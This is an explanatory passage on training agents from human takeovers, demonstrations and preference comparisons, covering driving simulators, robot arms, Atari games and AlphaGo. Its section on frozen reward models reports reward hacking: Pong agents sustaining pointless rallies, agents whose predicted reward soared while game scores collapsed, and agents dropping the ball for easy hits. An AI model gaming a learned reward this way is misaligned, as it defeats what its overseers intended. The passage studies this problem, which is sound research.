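Five students with driving licences and gaming experience trained agents in two driving simulators, MetaDrive and CARLA, and in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The table compares test results in MetaDrive, where agents had to reach a destination through heavy traffic on roads they hadn't trained on.

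| Training method | Total steps | Steps driven by a person | Crashes in training | Test drives completed | Crashes per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (TD3) | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,740 | 70% | 0.47 |
| Reinforcement learning (SAC) | 1,000,000 | 0 | 2,760 | 82% | 0.73 |
| Imitation of recordings | – | 30,000 | – | 7% | 2.17 |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 39,000 | 56 | 4.5% | 1.98 |
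| Proxy value propagation | 40,000 | 14,600 | 77 | 86% | 0.90 |

Proxy value propagation completed about twelve times as many test drives as imitation, with half as much human driving as the recordings contained. It also matched the success rate of the best reinforcement learner in 4 percent of the steps, but someone had to watch all 40,000 steps, which took about an hour. Human supervision made training safer, with far fewer crashes than the best reinforcement learner had, but the finished agent crashed more often per test drive than either reinforcement learner.

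The method did well in the other games too. In CARLA, its agent completed 73 percent of drives after 24,000 steps, compared with 47 percent for HG-DAgger and 20 percent for an agent that imitated recordings. Two reinforcement learners completed none after a million steps. In Grand Theft Auto V, training took 16 minutes, and the person drove for 1,200 of the 20,000 steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning took 300,000 steps to reach a similar level.

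These comparisons have some weaknesses. The researchers repeated the runs with human trainers fewer times than the other runs, and they don't report the spread of results for some rival methods, including HG-DAgger. They also report results for the best version of each agent from its whole training run, which makes every method look better than it would if training stopped at a fixed time.

Some of the gains came from making the agent easier to supervise. Participants found it exhausting to correct cars that swerved randomly, so the researchers removed random exploration and relied on the person to show the agent new behaviour. When they restored random exploration in CARLA, the person had to drive almost twice as many steps and the agent completed only 20 percent of its drives. The agent trained with the new method also steered more smoothly than one trained with an earlier takeover method,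 and participants rated it less stressful to train.

Forgetting was a problem here as well. Agents sometimes failed to accelerate from a standstill, although a person had shown them how several times, because those demonstrations made up a tiny part of the data. The researchers fixed this by drawing half of each training batch from the human takeovers, however rare they had become.

The method treats a lack of intervention as approval, so it relies on an attentive person. Let κ be the probability that the person overlooks an unwanted action, ε the probability that the person's own action is unwanted, and ψ the share of steps on which the person drives. Peng and colleagues prove that the discounted number of unwanted actions during training is at most

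(κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

With κ at 0.001, ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, this limit is 0.47 when the person drives 37 percent of the time and 0.15 when the person drives 5 percent. Most of the total comes from the person's own driving errors in the first case and from overlooked mistakes in the second. The person's attention therefore matters most towards the end of training, when they drive least.

Later work has tried to reduce the need for a person to watch constantly. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders and colleagues had already suggested that the person could take a break whenever the agent was far from danger. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes an agent that decides when to ask for help. On a simple MetaDrive road, the agent had learned to handle the curves after 2,000 steps and asked for help only near traffic cones and a roadblock.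 With an older method, which asked for help whenever the agent was uncertain, the agent kept asking for help it no longer needed.

The expert in that test was a program that had already practised driving for 20 million steps. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) used the same kind of program in place of a person to compare proxy value propagation with other takeover methods in MetaDrive. All the takeover methods made progress on the task, while imitating recordings did worse. These results apply to people only if people step in at similar moments and drive about as well as the program.

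### When people actually step in

The best recent evidence about real takeovers comes from robot tasks such as lifting and placing objects, not from games. In the *Q-OIL* study, Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. People controlled about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps in the 24 training runs.

Simulated supervisors often step in as soon as the agent chooses a bad action, but the real supervisors tended to wait until the robot had stopped making progress. According to a separately trained reference policy, the robot's individual actions looked about equally good just before a takeover and at other times. But just before a takeover, the robot was less likely to have moved closer to its goal over the last several steps.

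The researchers used this to build a simulated supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. On new data, it predicted 61 percent of real takeovers, compared with 45 percent for a model that reacted to single bad actions. However, fewer than one in five of its predicted takeovers happened, so most of the timing remains unexplained. The participants' task may also have shaped the result. The researchers say participants intervened when the robot seemed unsuccessful or too slow. If they had been told to do this, they were partly following instructions when they waited for progress to stall.

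People's corrections were often poor. After a typical correction, the robot needed about 3.2 times as many steps to reach the goal as after the best action, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30 percent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person stepped in. The human action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections, depending on the participant. This may be partly because a person who takes over starts from a position the robot has already made difficult.

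The trained robot also chose different actions from the ones people had shown it. In the situations where people had intervened, the final policy's actions had estimated values at least as high as those of the people's actions. The researchers think that people and robots often found different solutions, such as grasping an object from opposite sides. A method that keeps imitating the corrections could then pull the robot towards two incompatible plans.

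Another robot study found signs that constant imitation can limit how well a policy performs. In *ReF-HIL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to lay two branches of a cable into their slots while a person corrected it. After about 70 minutes, it succeeded in 90 percent of attempts. A version with an added penalty for departing from a policy based on human actions reached 45 percent and still needed help. They trained each version only once, so part of the gap may be luck.

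The quality of the supervisor also affects which learning method looks best. When Teegavarapu and colleagues used a perfect simulated expert, HG-DAgger was competitive with their own method, but it fell behind as the expert got worse. They ranked six methods by their performance with four human supervisors. The simulated supervisor that reacted to stalled progress produced the same ranking, while one that reacted to single bad actions favoured HG-DAgger. The driving studies that used an expert program may therefore have overestimated some methods, although nobody has repeated this comparison on driving games.

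### When a rescue rewards the mistake

A successful takeover can also teach the agent to value its mistake. On the twelve-square board, an agent in C1 should go up, which is worth 0.81 because it leads to the treasure in three moves. Suppose it moves right instead, into D1 beneath the pit. Left alone, it would then go up and fall in, so the mistake is worth −0.9. But if a person takes over in D1, moves the agent back to C1 and then on to the treasure, and the agent learns from those moves too, the mistake appears to lead to the treasure and to be worth 0.66.

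This value is correct for an agent that has learned to make the rescue itself, but far too high for one that still goes up from D1. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) identifies this overestimation as a problem when robots learn from successful attempts that included a takeover. Its method finds the stretch of poor actions before the takeover and lowers their values, which raised average success by 24.5 percent on five real-robot tasks.

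Extra reward for the person's actions makes the problem worse. With a bonus of 0.3 for the first move of the rescue, the value of the mistake in C1 rises to 0.9 × (0.729 + 0.3), or 0.93. This is higher than the value of going up, so the agent will learn to walk into the dead end. Proxy value propagation carries a similar risk because it gives the person's action a value of 1 and passes part of that value back to the agent's previous action.

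*Q-OIL* does use a bonus, because even clumsy corrections can guide a beginner. To keep the bonus from spreading to other states, Teegavarapu and colleagues train two value functions. The first learns only from the task's reward. The second adds the bonus for the current action but takes the next state's value from the first. In the example, the rescue move in D1 gets the full bonus, while the mistake in C1 stays at 0.66. When they used a single value function on a 20 × 20 grid, the bonus spread to every state the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck before reaching the goal.

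Other methods penalise the agent's last action before a takeover, which works only if people step in at consistent moments. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, asked two robot operators to watch 100 videos of failed attempts five times each and mark when they would intervene. More than half of each operator's interventions shifted by over a third of a second between viewings, and 13 percent of one operator's shifted by more than 3.3 seconds. The robot in the cable experiment makes ten decisions a second, so a 3.3-second shift would move the penalty 33 decisions earlier or later.

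## Demonstrations and preferences in Atari games

Takeovers only help if someone is watching at the right moment. People can also teach an agent without watching it constantly, by recording their own games before training starts or by comparing short clips of the agent's play. In 2017 and 2018, researchers tested both methods on Atari games and then combined them.

### Keeping human play in memory

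A deep Q-network, a common method for Atari games in 2017, uses a neural network for Q-learning. The program stores the agent's moves in a replay memory and trains the network on samples from it. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) added human play to this memory. One person played each of 42 games three to twelve times, which gave 5,574 to 75,472 recorded moves per game, or roughly 6 to 84 minutes of play.

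The agent first trains on the recordings alone, for 750,000 updates. Q-learning by itself would go wrong at this stage, because the recordings contain only the moves the person chose. In C2 on the twelve-square board, a careful player always goes up, so no recording shows that going right leads into the pit. The network's untrained estimate for "right" could be any number, say 2. Since Q-learning uses the highest estimated value among the actions in the next state, it would raise the value of moving from B2 to C2 towards 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is more than the total reward the game can give.

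To prevent this, the researchers added a term called the margin loss:

max over a [ Q(s, a) + m(a) ] − Q(s, a_person)

Here m(a) is 0 for the person's action and 0.8 for every other action. The loss is 0 only when the network's value for the person's action is at least 0.8 higher than its value for any other action. If the person chose "up", and the network gives "up" a value of 0.5 and "right" a value of 2, the loss is 2 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 2.3, so training raises "up" and lowers "right". Temporal-difference updates on the same recordings keep the values consistent from one state to the next, so that ordinary reinforcement learning can take over later.

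The margin loss ranks actions but doesn't measure how much better one is than another. In C2, going up is worth 0.9 and going left, a safe detour, is worth 0.73, but the loss still pushes for a gap of 0.8. The order is still right if the person chose the best move, but if they chose a poor one, the loss pushes the agent to rate it above better moves.

Once the agent starts playing, its own moves fill the replay memory, with its newest moves replacing its oldest. The program never deletes the human moves, and it gives them extra priority when choosing what to train on. The margin loss still applies to the human moves but not to the agent's. In the hardest games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, the program used the human moves more often as training went on. Hester and colleagues think the human moves became more useful as the agent reached new screens.

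### Faster starts and mixed finishes

The researchers compared this method with a similar deep Q-network that had no demonstrations, running each four times per game. Over the first million steps, the agents with demonstrations scored higher in 41 of the 42 games. On average, the agents without demonstrations took 83 million steps to catch up.

The advantage was much less consistent over the full 200 million steps. The agents without demonstrations scored higher in 22 of the 42 games when each method was judged by its best stretch of 3 million steps. The table gives examples from both groups of games.

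| Game | Person's scores | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 32,300 to 34,900 | 576 | 0 | 4,638 |
| Private Eye | 70,375 to 74,456 | 43,048 | 154 | 42,457 |
| Hero | 35,155 to 99,320 | 5,903 | 22,290 | 105,929 |
| Pong | −12 to 0 | −20 | 17 | 11 |
| Enduro | 383 to 803 | 135 | 2,200 | 1,930 |
| Gravitar | 2,950 to 13,400 | 248 | 2,796 | 1,685 |
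| Video Pinball | 8,409 to 32,420 | 10,656 | 101,340 | 19,123 |

Demonstrations helped most in games where an agent seldom finds a reward by accident. In Private Eye, imitation alone did as well as the full method, so reinforcement learning seems to have added nothing. Demonstrations lowered scores in Pong, Enduro and Video Pinball, which may be because the demonstrator was weak, since agents without demonstrations easily outplayed the person. They also lowered scores in Gravitar, but a weak demonstrator can't be the reason there, because the person's best score was almost five times that of either agent.

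The method beat the best published scores of comparable agents in 11 games. But in four of them (Alien, Asteroids, Battle Zone and Gravitar), the comparison agent without demonstrations scored even higher. Those four records are therefore probably due more to changes that both agents shared, such as a logarithmic scale for rewards, than to the demonstrations. Earlier agents had counted every reward as at most 1, so in Private Eye a reward of 25,000 counted the same as one of 10.

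The learning rule greatly affected how much the recordings helped. Two older methods that also put human moves in the replay memory, but had no margin loss, did much worse in Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert with the same recordings. Only one person supplied the demonstrations for each game, so the study can't show how much the results depend on who gave the demonstrations.

### When an imitator copies the wrong thing

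Agents trained only by imitation fell short of the person's best score in all 42 games. Distribution shift is one likely reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a form of the problem in which giving an imitator more information makes it play worse.

Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. An imitator that can see the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on. This predicts the recorded driver's actions well, because someone who is braking usually keeps braking for a while. On the road, the imitator never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after it has braked. An imitator that can't see the dashboard has to watch for pedestrians.

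The same thing could happen on the twelve-square board if the screen displayed the last move. A person who goes up, up, right, right, right repeats the previous move three times out of four, so an imitator that always repeated its last move would predict most of the recorded moves correctly. When it played, it would go up to A3 and then keep pushing against the top edge.

De Haan and colleagues tested this in Pong, Enduro and Up'n Down by adding a small number to the screen that identified the previous action. Imitators given the number needed many more demonstrations to play as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the imitator given the number predicted moves better in recordings it hadn't trained on, but scored worse when it played. Testing an imitator on recordings therefore may not reveal the problem.

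In an earlier study that they cite, an imitator in Grand Theft Auto V was also given the car's recent path. It predicted the expert's driving better than an imitator without that information, but drove only about half as far and had about twice as many collisions.

To correct the confusion, the researchers trained one network to imitate the expert with any combination of its inputs hidden. They first compressed each Pong screen into 30 numbers, which allows more than a billion combinations. The program played rounds with some of these combinations, used the final scores to estimate whether each input helped or hurt, and then hid the harmful ones. In Pong and Up'n Down, this restored the score to that of an imitator that used the same compression and had never received the added number. In Enduro, it recovered only part of the loss.

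The program could also ask the expert for the right action in situations where the combinations disagreed most. This worked in Mountain Car and with a simulated hopping robot. It took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds for the car and tens of thousands for the robot. It didn't work in the Atari games. The researchers think agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for scoring well.

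The experts in these tests were trained agents, and the researchers added the misleading number themselves, so the results don't show how often human recordings cause this confusion. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats copying previous actions as a widespread problem and presents a remedy that doesn't require extra play or questions to the expert.

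### One demonstration, learned from the end

A program can also use a demonstration without imitating its actions. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) used one only to choose where the agent started each round.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb down a ladder and a rope, go down another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder to get the first key. An agent that moves at random earns a reward about once in half a million steps. Salimans and Chen illustrate the difficulty with a walk along a cliff, where each step offers two actions and the wrong one means falling and starting again. Finding the end of an N-step cliff by chance takes on the order of 2^N steps, or about a million when N is 20. If the agent first practises the last step, then the last two and so on, the number of steps needed grows only with N², which is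 400 when N is 20.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent started from positions saved during a person's demonstration. It first started near the end of the recording and learned from the game's own score. Once at least 20 percent of its attempts matched or beat the person's score from that point on, the program moved the starting point earlier. This continued until the agent could play from the beginning. Adjusting the starting point to the agent's progress was crucial, because a fixed schedule didn't produce good results on difficult tasks such as this one.

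The researchers were novices at the game. They recorded about 15 minutes of play with a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes, and reached 71,500 points. The trained agent scored 74,500, more than any previously published result. It mostly followed the researchers' route but collected more diamonds. It also used a key that reappears after a while, which the researchers hadn't known about.

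However, the policy was fragile. The average score fell to 10,000 when the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, and to 8,400 when 1 percent of the agent's actions were random. The researchers informally observed that human players also lose points under such conditions, but fewer. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so the researchers ran it only once and couldn't tell how reliably the method works. The method did much worse in Gravitar and Pitfall, and it requires a game that can restart from any saved position.

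Agents have since learned such games without demonstrations. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes a 2020 agent that succeeded in 57 Atari games with the help of a meta-controller, which manages how the agent learns in each game. The agent was Agent57, and the games included Montezuma's Revenge. Human recordings can still reduce how much an agent has to explore.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

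All these reinforcement learners could use the game's score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) withheld the score and trained agents on people's preferences between pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds.

The agent plays, the person compares pairs, and the reward model trains, all at the same time. The person can also call a tie or skip a pair that is too hard to judge.

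The model predicts a reward for each moment of play. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of these rewards over the two clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

P(first) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the sums are 2 and 1, the probability that the person prefers the first clip is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73 percent. Training reduces the error, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's choice. The error is 0.31 if they prefer the first clip and 1.31 if they prefer the second, so an unexpected choice changes the model more.

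The prediction depends only on the difference between the sums. Clips with sums of 102 and 101 would also give 73 percent, so the comparisons don't fix a zero point for the reward, and the program rescales the model's output before the agent uses it. The researchers also assumed that people choose at random 10 percent of the time, which lowers the prediction in the example to 71 percent. This assumption has a larger effect when the sums are far apart. With a difference of 10, the plain formula gives the clip with the lower sum a 1 in 22,000 chance of being preferred, so one labelling mistake would badly distort the model. Allowing for mistakes raises that chance to about 5 percent.

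Christiano and colleagues hired contractors to compare clips from seven Atari games. The contractors first played each game for five minutes, then took three to five seconds per comparison. Each agent trained on 5,500 comparisons, which took about five hours of human time and covered less than 1 percent of its play. The researchers estimated that labelling cost $36 at the US minimum wage and computing cost $25.

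The researchers also trained agents using simulated labellers that always preferred the clip with the higher game score. With these labels, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in Beam Rider and Pong, and eventually in Seaquest and Q\*bert. They improved in Breakout and Space Invaders but stayed well below that level. Human labels usually worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. In Q\*bert, the agent with human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

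In Enduro, a racing game in which the player earns points by overtaking, agents trained on human labels did better than agents trained on the game's own score. Agents seldom overtook by accident, so the score gave them little to learn from. People preferred clips in which the car made any progress towards passing another, which rewarded the agent for partial success. The human-label results for Enduro and the other games each came from a single run.

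Preferences can also produce a style of play that the game's score doesn't reward. With about 1,300 comparisons, the researchers taught an Enduro agent to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. It did so for much of the game, though changes in the background disrupted this behavior.

### Combining demonstrations and preferences

An agent that learns only from preferences still has to find something worth comparing. If neither clip shows any progress, the person can't say much about which is better. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, addressed this by adding the recordings of Hester and colleagues, and tested four set-ups on nine games:

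- imitation of the demonstrations alone
- preferences alone
- demonstrations and preferences
- demonstrations, preferences and automatic labels, in which the program pairs clips of the agent's early play with clips of the person's and marks the person's as better.

In the last two set-ups, the agent first trained on the demonstrations and then learned from the reward model, while the margin loss and the permanent memory of human play stayed in place. The researchers used up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips per agent, 500 of them at the start, and repeated the tests with a half, a quarter and a sixth as many. They estimated that a person could label 750 comparisons an hour, so the full number would take about nine hours. Most labels came from a program with access to the game's score.

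The table shows average scores with the full number of simulated labels. The last column gives the earlier results of Hester and colleagues, whose agents had the same demonstrations and the game's own reward.

| Game | Person | Preferences only | Demonstrations, preferences and automatic labels | Demonstrations and game reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
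| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |

In Hero, the ninth game, the agent with automatic labels scored 35,000, and demonstrations again helped greatly.

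In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress with preferences alone but did once demonstrations were added. A fifth of the recorded demonstrations, typically one playthrough, was enough for a significant improvement. Across all the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

In Enduro, demonstrations made the agent worse. The demonstrator averaged 641 points, and an agent that learned from preferences alone scored more than twice as much, so the margin loss was pulling the agent towards the demonstrator's weaker play. When the researchers gradually removed the margin loss during training, the Enduro score rose, but performance fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still depended on the demonstrations. Poor demonstrations don't always do lasting harm, though. The demonstrator lost at Pong on average,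 but agents reached 19 points with or without the demonstrations.

Automatic labels can do harm in a similar way. They helped in the three games that were hardest to explore, but hurt performance in Breakout. Strong Breakout players send the ball through a gap so that it bounces behind the bricks. The person in the recordings never did this, yet the program always labelled the person's clips as better than the agent's.

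In the detailed results, adding preferences to demonstrations worked better than imitation alone in eight of nine games, though the paper's summary counts seven. The exception was Private Eye, where preferences made the agent play much worse unless the program also added automatic labels.

Comparisons can also miss important differences in reward. A clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 just as it loses to one worth 100. In Seaquest, a submarine game, this made it hard for the agent to learn how valuable it is to bring rescued divers to the surface. The researchers had also hidden the end of each game from the agents and used a small penalty instead. The agent gained more from the extra shooting time underwater than it lost from the penalty, so it never learned to come up for air.

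The choice of learning algorithm affected the results as much as the human input did. In Enduro, Christiano and colleagues' agent scored about 0 with simulated preferences, while Ibarz and colleagues' deep Q-network scored 1,600. In Beam Rider, Christiano and colleagues' agent scored 10,000 and the deep Q-network scored 3,000. The advantage of human labels in the earlier Enduro test may therefore have depended on an algorithm that was unusually bad at that game.

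### What the real labellers rewarded

Ibarz and colleagues also hired contractors to compare clips for agents trained with demonstrations. Human labels gave better results than simulated ones only in Beam Rider. Results were similar in most games, but human labels were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

This was partly because people wanted something different from a high score. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than winning points, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeller marked clips down when the character died, although dying doesn't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive.

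The labels also suggest that people tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent moved in a promising direction. This left the agent repeating fruitless behaviour, as the robot had when its trainers praised each step towards its goal. Demonstrations showed the agent where to go more reliably.

People also made plain mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of their labels. When the researchers added errors to simulated labels, error rates in this range made little difference in most games but significantly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Errors therefore explain part of the gap in that game, and the penalty for dying explains another part. The study had only one human-labelled run per condition, which is too few to determine how much each contributed.

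### When the feedback stops

Reward models are open to reward hacking because they learn from only a small sample of play. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. Their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had apparently learned only part of what makes good play from the early clips.

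Ibarz and colleagues tested the problem more directly by taking the reward model from the most successful run in each game, freezing it and using it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, although a fixed model might seem easier to learn from than a changing one. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. As training went on, the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed.

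This is another case of distribution shift. The reward model had learned from clips of the first agent's play, and the second agent found situations those clips didn't cover, where the predicted reward was far too high. When comparisons continue during training, a labeller sees such behaviour as soon as it becomes common and can mark it as bad. Agents with continuing feedback also had drops in score while their predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors, but they recovered. The researchers found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback had stopped.

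Continuing feedback can correct the model's errors, but not a labeller's own priorities. For example, the Pong and Breakout agents that missed the ball had human feedback throughout training, but it favoured easy hits.

Some systems stop the feedback early to save human time. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), people guide an agent for five minutes in Bowling, or ten in the two maze games that Zhang and colleagues used. The agent then continues to learn without them, from a model based on preferences instead of raw scores. If the agent finds a loophole in this second phase, no one will label it.

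### Several kinds of feedback at once

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can narrow down the possible reward functions more than demonstrations or corrections can. A demonstration shows only that the person's route is at least as good as others from the same starting point, while a comparison can rank any two routes.

However, the proof allows comparisons across all possible routes, while in practice people can compare only the clips they have. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent without demonstrations produced almost nothing worth comparing. Comparisons can therefore fail where a single recorded game helps, even though they can be more informative in principle.

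*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) extends the idea behind automatic labels. Its reward model learns to rank good demonstrations above the agent's own play and bad demonstrations below it, while also learning from ordinary comparisons. When feedback was limited, this worked better than the usual approach of training on demonstrations first and preferences afterwards. Combining several types of feedback often helped too, although programs rather than people supplied all the feedback.

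*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) also used simulated feedback. It compared ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and two kinds of description on ten simulated robot and driving tasks. One kind of description assigned a value to a group of similar situations, and the other ranked two such groups. Descriptions generally gave the best results but would be hard to collect from people. On each task, at least one other type of feedback matched or beat comparisons.

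When Metz and colleagues averaged the reward models from all six feedback types, the agent matched the best single type on one running task, but on a walking task it did no better than the average of the six. Preliminary tests suggested that combining a few well-chosen types works better than combining all six. A reward model's agreement with the true reward was a poor predictor of the agent's performance. Some agents came close to expert level with a reward model that agreed only weakly with the true reward.

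These studies limit feedback by the number of items, but different kinds of items can take very different amounts of human effort. For the simulated landing task LunarLander, *MAVRL* (2026) allows 256 comparisons, 256 ratings, 256 stop signals and 32 demonstrations. Christiano's contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, and at that rate 256 comparisons would take a person about 13 to 21 minutes. The time for 32 demonstrations would depend on how long each landing lasts and how many attempts the person needs to make a good one.

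## Learning from human games or from none: Go

The human games used to train Go agents came from experts, whereas some of the Atari recordings came from weak players. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained Go agents both with and without human games, which allows a comparison.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no program can examine every line of play.

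### AlphaGo: imitation, then self-play

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go. The team began with imitation learning, training a neural network to predict experts' moves in 30 million positions from the KGS Go Server, a website where people play each other. On positions it hadn't seen, the network predicted the expert's move 57.0 percent of the time, compared with 44.4 percent for the best earlier program.

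A copy of this network then trained through self-play with a policy-gradient method, and it won more than 80 percent of its games against the imitation network.

AlphaGo also needed a value network to estimate who was winning, and by 2016 self-play had already replaced human games as its training data. A network trained on the human games memorised their results, because neighbouring positions in a game are almost identical and share the same result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. The researchers instead used 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, and the error on new positions fell to 0.234.

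During a game, AlphaGo used both kinds of network to guide a search through possible continuations. The imitation network suggested better moves for this search than the stronger self-play network did. The researchers presume this is because people choose a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016, a later version, AlphaGo Lee, won 4–1 against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

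### AlphaGo Zero: no human games

AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017. It started from random play and had no human games to learn from. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that gives each move a probability, P, and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position, at every step taking the move with the highest total of

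Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average value of the positions that simulations have reached through that move, N(s, a) is the number of times they have tried it, N is the total for all moves, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves to which the network gives a high probability and which the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there.

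The search usually chooses better moves than the network would by itself, so the network trains to imitate the search instead of human experts. Suppose the network gives an opening move a probability of 0.2, but the search tries it in 800 of the 1,600 simulations. Training then pushes the probability towards 0.5. It also pushes the network's estimate of who will win towards the game's actual result. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

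To compare self-play with human data, the researchers trained a second network of the same design on the KGS games. It predicted the professional's move in 54.3 percent of positions from professional games, compared with 49.0 percent for AlphaGo Zero's network after three days. The human-trained player was also stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours and ended up much stronger.

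The paper shows the size of this gap on a graph of Elo ratings but doesn't give it as a number. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often each will win. A player rated 200 points higher is expected to win about 75 percent of games.

The paper is also inconsistent about which network better predicted the winners of professional games. The text says it was the human-trained network, but a table gives that network the larger error, 0.207 against 0.177.

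### How much came from dropping human games

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. This result is weak evidence about the effect of human data, because the two programs also differed in their networks and search methods.

Silver and colleagues measured the effect of the network design separately. They trained four networks on the same self-play games and used each to guide the same search. A residual network, which has shortcuts between its layers, rated more than 600 Elo points higher than the older design. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. A player with a 1,200-point lead is expected to win 999 of 1,000 games, so a better network alone could account for the 100–0 score.

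AlphaGo Zero is most usefully compared with AlphaGo Master, which had the same network design and learning algorithm but began by imitating human games.

| Program | Began with human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee. Master, which still used human data, was already 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over Master corresponds to an expected win rate of about 87 percent, and it won 89 games in a 100-game match against Master.

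Even those 327 points may not all come from dropping human games. Master also used hand-designed descriptions of the board and a fast program that played simulated games to the end. The paper doesn't report how long Master trained, and each program seems to come from a single training run.

### Openings and ladders

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go, though in a different order. After three hours of training, it concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its games showed an understanding of territory and of which groups could survive.

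Go players study joseki, standard sequences of moves in a corner. The researchers tracked five that are common in professional play, including the small avalanche and the knight's move pincer, and all five appeared during the three days of self-play. At 47 hours, the agent's most frequent corner sequence was a 3-3 invasion that professionals also play. Later, it more often played a variation that people had not known.

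Ladders are among the first things people learn in Go, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it at every step. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* explains that a person sees the repeating pattern and extends it, while the program had to learn from semi-random experiments. This explanation is plausible, but Silver and colleagues report the delay without testing its cause.

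### Can human examples hold a learner back?

Silver and colleagues argue that human data may limit how well a learner can perform. A network trained only to imitate people learns to predict their moves even when better ones exist, so a perfect imitator would repeat their mistakes. The computer scientist Satinder Singh concluded, in a commentary quoted by Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), that reinforcement learning can do much better than systems that rely on human expertise.

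The argument that human data limits an agent to the level of its teachers is weaker for an agent that only starts from human games. The original AlphaGo soon surpassed its imitation network through self-play, and Master, which also started from human games, beat top professionals 60–0 online.

Starting from human games could still do subtler harm by giving good but unusual moves such low probabilities that the search ignores them. But agents trained only by self-play can develop the same problem, as KataGo did.

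### Human positions return in KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program, developed mainly by David Wu, that learns by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. For the first 117 days of a training run that began in December 2019, it used no outside games. But it had blind spots, good moves that it hardly ever considered. KataGo's documentation shows a position in which an older network gave the correct move a probability of 0.008 percent.

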